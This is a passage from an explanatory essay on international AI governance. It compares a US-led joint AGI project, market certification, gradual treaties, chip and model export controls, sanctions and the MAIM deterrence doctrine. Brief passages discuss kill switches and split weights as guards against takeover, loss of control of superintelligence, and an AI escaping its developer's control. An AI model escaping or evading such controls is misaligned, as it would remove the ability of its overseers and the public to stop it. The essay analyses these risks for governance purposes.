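|---|---|
| **United States** | 52% |
| **The eight other founders together** | 15% |
| **Countries in good standing** | 10%, half of it split equally and half by population |
| **Other buyers, including companies** | 23% |

Votes would be proportional to equity, though companies could not vote. The United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States alone, or any four of the nine founders, could block a release. China could not block one alone, even if it bought all the equity on sale.

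A country outside the project would be in good standing if it stopped training leading models. It would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, the right to trade in AI products, a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty, and some equity in the project. If every country qualified and the project paid out $1 trillion a year, India would receive about $9 billion, or $6 per person, while a country of one million people would receive about $260 million, or $260 per person. The money would matter much more to very small countries than to India, which is far more likely to build strong AI. Countries that kept training leading models would lose all AI-related trade.

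The United States might join to share the costs and secure its supply of chips. The other founders could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines or sell them to China. Forethought acknowledges many such threats look unlikely today but expects governments to act differently if they believe AGI is close.

The plan relies on the American government staying bound by the rules once it has AGI. To guard against a takeover, leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights. But half the data centres would be on American soil, where the government could try to disable the switches. The treaty is also interim, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. By the time they negotiated those terms, the other founders might have little left that the United States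 needed.

China would probably feel threatened by a project that gave the United States a majority and aimed to build superintelligence with training runs three to ten times larger than they would otherwise be. Forethought responds that a decisive lead would let the project pause at dangerous moments. This might help with the risk of losing control, but China would have to trust American restraint when China was weakest.

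### Closing markets to uncertified states

Robert Trager and his colleagues proposed a different incentive in 2023. A new international organisation would certify that a country's regulation of civilian AI met agreed standards. It would judge governments instead of individual companies. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. Aviation already works somewhat like this, since the UN's aviation agency audits how well countries oversee their airlines and the United States restricts airlines from countries that fall short.

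If members banned AI-related imports from uncertified countries, the ban would put the most pressure on countries that earn a lot from those exports. Suppose avoiding oversight is worth 30% as much to a country as its AI-related exports. The country would do better by seeking certification only if members bought more than 30% of those exports. The first few members would therefore give up trade without much effect, but each new member would increase the trade a country lost by staying out.

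The scheme would have much less effect on the United States. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* cites an EU estimate that the bloc depends on foreign suppliers for over 80% of its key digital products and services, so European governments could hardly close their markets to American AI if Washington refused certification. As more companies use AI, a ban on goods made with it could become a ban on nearly all trade. Limiting the ban to chips, cloud services and AI models would make it easier to enforce, but it would hurt fewer exporters. Neither version would affect military projects.

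### Starting with smaller commitments

Scher and colleagues would bring states in gradually. Their draft begins with transparency and confidence-building measures, then adds restrictions as political will grows, until the full limits apply. They point out that arms control has usually developed this way and that governments can take the first steps now. They aim this approach mainly at the United States and China, which reject the full limits today but have agreed to set up an incident channel.

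States might never get past the first stage, as the partial nuclear test ban shows. Requiring reports without limiting training could make a close race more dangerous, if Armstrong and colleagues are right. The limits would also become less effective over time as algorithms improved. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a state that took six years to reach the full limits could by then match Grok 4's training with a permitted run. Governments could agree at the outset on events that would trigger the next stage, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control, but they would still have to agree that such an event had happened.

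Scher and colleagues expect most other countries to follow the two leaders, partly because of their influence and partly in return for security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The coalition would keep AI chips and chipmaking equipment from states that stayed out. Scher and colleagues think the council could later admit states with significant power or leverage over AI, and membership might attract a country such as India more than access to chips would.

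### Withholding chips

The United States already tries to deny China advanced chips, but it has changed its rules repeatedly.

| Date | American policy |
|---|---|
| **October 2022** | Controls begin on the export of advanced AI chips to China |
| **April 2025** | Nvidia needs a licence to sell China the H20, a chip it designed to comply with earlier controls |
| **July 2025** | The United States lifts the H20 restrictions |
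| **January 2026** | Officials start considering sales of the more powerful H200 to China case by case |
| **November 2026** | Suppliers need licences for chips that Chinese companies will use in large amounts at data centres abroad |

Smuggling has weakened the controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates its scale in two ways. The first starts from indictments and press reports, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents went missing or to China by the end of 2025. After adjusting for false allegations and undetected cases, it gives a median estimate of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by their likely sales and gives 700,000. The two results are reassuringly close, but the first depends on a guess that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of the trade, with a plausible range of 10% to 80%.

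A smuggler with a 25% chance of being caught would be deterred only by a penalty at least three times the gain. American prosecutors had charged 17 people by November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. The company under investigation, Megaspeed, is a cloud provider that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia equipment. Nvidia put it on a no-sell list in June 2025, but a Malaysian subsidiary reportedly received large shipments for another eight months. Megaspeed says it complies with the law. Customs records also suggest leakage through Malaysia. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

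Tighter rules also led Chinese companies to rent more chips in Southeast Asia, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, released a rule to stop this. It was due to take effect on 19 November, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a company from China or another restricted country access to more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is about 750 H100s, in one data centre or several linked ones, as UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers* reports. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would take 39 days to reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP. The rule would therefore hinder the training of leading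 models, but not runs at MIRI's limit.

Most chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil will also need licences. American companies there are exempt but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions.

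The rule may face legal challenges. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that providing computing power was not an export, and had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. BIS now says its 2023 rules already banned such rentals to Chinese companies. Foreign companies that relied on the earlier advice will probably trust American assurances less.

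### Withholding models

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to be sure of complying. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around safeguards meant to limit a model's use for some cybersecurity tasks. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American export control on a particular leading model. The government lifted the control on 30 June, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

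A government can withhold a model much faster than it can withhold chips, because the developer can switch off access the same day. This works only while the developer keeps the weights secret. The order that blocked access to Anthropic's model cut off allies as well as rivals. Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic* quotes the British politician Al Carns as saying that British researchers had been studying the model and hospitals had been trying it out. A similar order while an agreement was in force could stop foreign testers from checking an American model.

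European experts disagreed about how to respond. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted a joint European effort like the one that created Airbus. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with such models and should secure access through contracts, backed by trade threats. Raconteur found that most European companies still put performance ahead of independence. But in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (October 2026), Reiners wrote that the brief shutoff had strengthened Europe's desire for its own AI.

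### Does denial lead to agreement?

Denying chips to states could prepare for an agreement by keeping the number of capable states small and giving suppliers something to trade. It also produces records that inspectors could use. The November rule makes suppliers find out who ultimately uses their chips, and Malaysia's trade minister said that month that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. These disclosures would be close to a declaration, but they would go to Malaysia rather than to an international agency. But even if companies report honestly, their records will miss smuggled chips, so controls that encourage smuggling make a register less complete.

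China has responded by trying to replace American chips. After Washington lifted its restrictions on the H20, Beijing restricted imports of the chip. A government that wanted only computing power would have allowed them, so Beijing presumably also wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers or reduce its dependence on Nvidia. China has not yet achieved that independence, and Huawei remains far behind Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* puts Huawei's 2024 output of its main AI chip at about 200,000, compared with roughly a million Nvidia processors legally delivered to China.

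America's allies are hedging too. In June 2026 the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains, while the United States was restricting their access to leading models. In Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere says governments will work with the American system where they can and "build around what we can't".

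Denying China chips has probably given the United States more time, but the measures described here don't offer China more chips in return for limits on strong AI. The conditions for H200 sales in the Federal Register (2026) concern American supply, the buyer's security and independent testing of the chips. Without an offer that links supply to oversight, China has strong reason to keep building its own chips, and each success will reduce what the United States can offer.

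### Punishing and stopping forbidden projects

Under MIRI's draft, a state that worked towards superintelligence would first face diplomacy, visa bans and economic sanctions. Sanctions would work best on a country that traded heavily with the coalition and did not think its survival depended on AI. Gary Hufbauer and his colleagues judged about a third of 204 uses of sanctions at least partly successful. The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined an earlier set of 115 cases and accepted only five as successes. Both counts may understate how well sanctions work, because a state that gives in to a threat immediately is never sanctioned. But sanctions often take years to work, and a forbidden training run might finish much sooner.

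If pressure failed, members that found the project in time could "disrupt, slow, or impede" it by other means, which for MIRI include force as a last resort. Scher and colleagues are optimistic about stopping rogue states if verification is strong and the political will exists, but admit that success is hard to predict. They also warn that leaders who feared a secret project might consider abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Even a false alarm could therefore end the agreement.

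### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

No coalition could safely coerce the United States or China. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the two can deter each other instead. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the AI company Scale AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

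The argument has four steps:

1. If one state seems about to gain control of superintelligence, its rivals will fear either that it will dominate them or that it will lose control of the AI.
2. They can see the attempt coming.
3. They can sabotage it before it succeeds.
4. Since each state expects sabotage, none makes the attempt.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers already deter one another from seeking dominance in AI. If so, deterrence would restrain even states that refuse to sign an agreement. But it would do little for most countries, because they could not credibly threaten the United States or China.

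The comparison between Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and nuclear deterrence is weak in one respect. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone would notice. Under MAIM, a state has to act before the harm occurs, using intelligence that may be wrong. The attacks on Iran's nuclear sites are a closer precedent, and they left inspectors knowing less about Iran's nuclear program.

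It is also unclear what should trigger sabotage. A rival might object to a training run of a certain size, to AI that does most of its own research, or to a new model in military use. AI improves in small steps, so a state could keep advancing without any one step seeming worth a war. If each side drew the line in a different place, one could cross the other's line without knowing.

States that couldn't see each other's AI projects clearly would be more likely to misjudge them, and a state that feared sabotage would have good reason to hide or protect its best project. Suppose the United States and China each had a 3% chance every year of mistaking an ordinary project for a bid for superintelligence. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such mistake would be 46%.

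Sabotage could also lead to war. Suppose a government believes it faces a 20% chance of ruin from a rival's project, and that sabotage has a 50% chance of stopping the project. Sabotage would reduce that risk by ten percentage points. If it also brought more than a 10% chance of an equally ruinous war, the government should hold back, and a rival that understood this might ignore threats of sabotage. Even successful sabotage might only delay the project, so the government might have to take the same risk again.

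Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states agree on which projects are destabilising, explain how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and allow more transparency. These measures would reduce the danger, but they require many of the same definitions and inspections as a treaty. MAIM is most useful as a reason to negotiate a treaty. If both governments expected sabotage, each would gain by proving that its projects were permitted. Each would still have to trust the other not to use inspections to choose targets.

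### Who would check the enforcers?

The NPT gave its members unequal rights to nuclear weapons. MIRI's draft would apply the same training limits to everyone, but the United States and China could each veto a challenge inspection of its own sites. Each could still watch the other through its own inspectors and intelligence, but a third country that suspected both would have no one to appeal to. Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement partly because a small council can change the rules quickly.

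Forethought's project would be more unequal, since members could develop AI that others had to give up. Forethought admits that founding the project with only a small group of members would be unjust to most of the world's people, but thinks this may be the only feasible way to stop a single country from making every decision.

Governments that had no part in writing the rules may still have to enforce them. Malaysian customs officers and European regulators, for example, would have to trace chips and inspect companies. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help set controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed". The European Commission wants access to American models but says its own laws are not negotiable. If such governments thought the rules merely protected American and Chinese companies, they might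 sign them but enforce them half-heartedly.

Reluctant states would have some reason for suspicion. Officials who approve training runs and grant exceptions could favour their own country's companies, or call a competitor's research dangerous. A government could also turn its power to monitor data centres and researchers against its critics at home. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. Their argument is persuasive if superintelligence is near, but if it is decades away, governments would have these powers long before that danger existed.

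Scher and colleagues suggest shared control between countries, narrow powers and transparency as safeguards. Inspectors from other countries and an independent appeals panel would also make abuse harder, though both would slow decisions and the two leading powers might reject them. Countries are also likely to clash over when to lift the restrictions. Scher and colleagues would lift them after researchers had spent years solving AI safety problems and experts agreed that the methods worked, but they do not specify the exact conditions. If only Washington and Beijing could decide when the conditions had been met, other countries might wait as long as the NPT's members have waited for nuclear disarmament. A fixed date for renewing the agreement, with a vote for every member, would give those countries some leverage.
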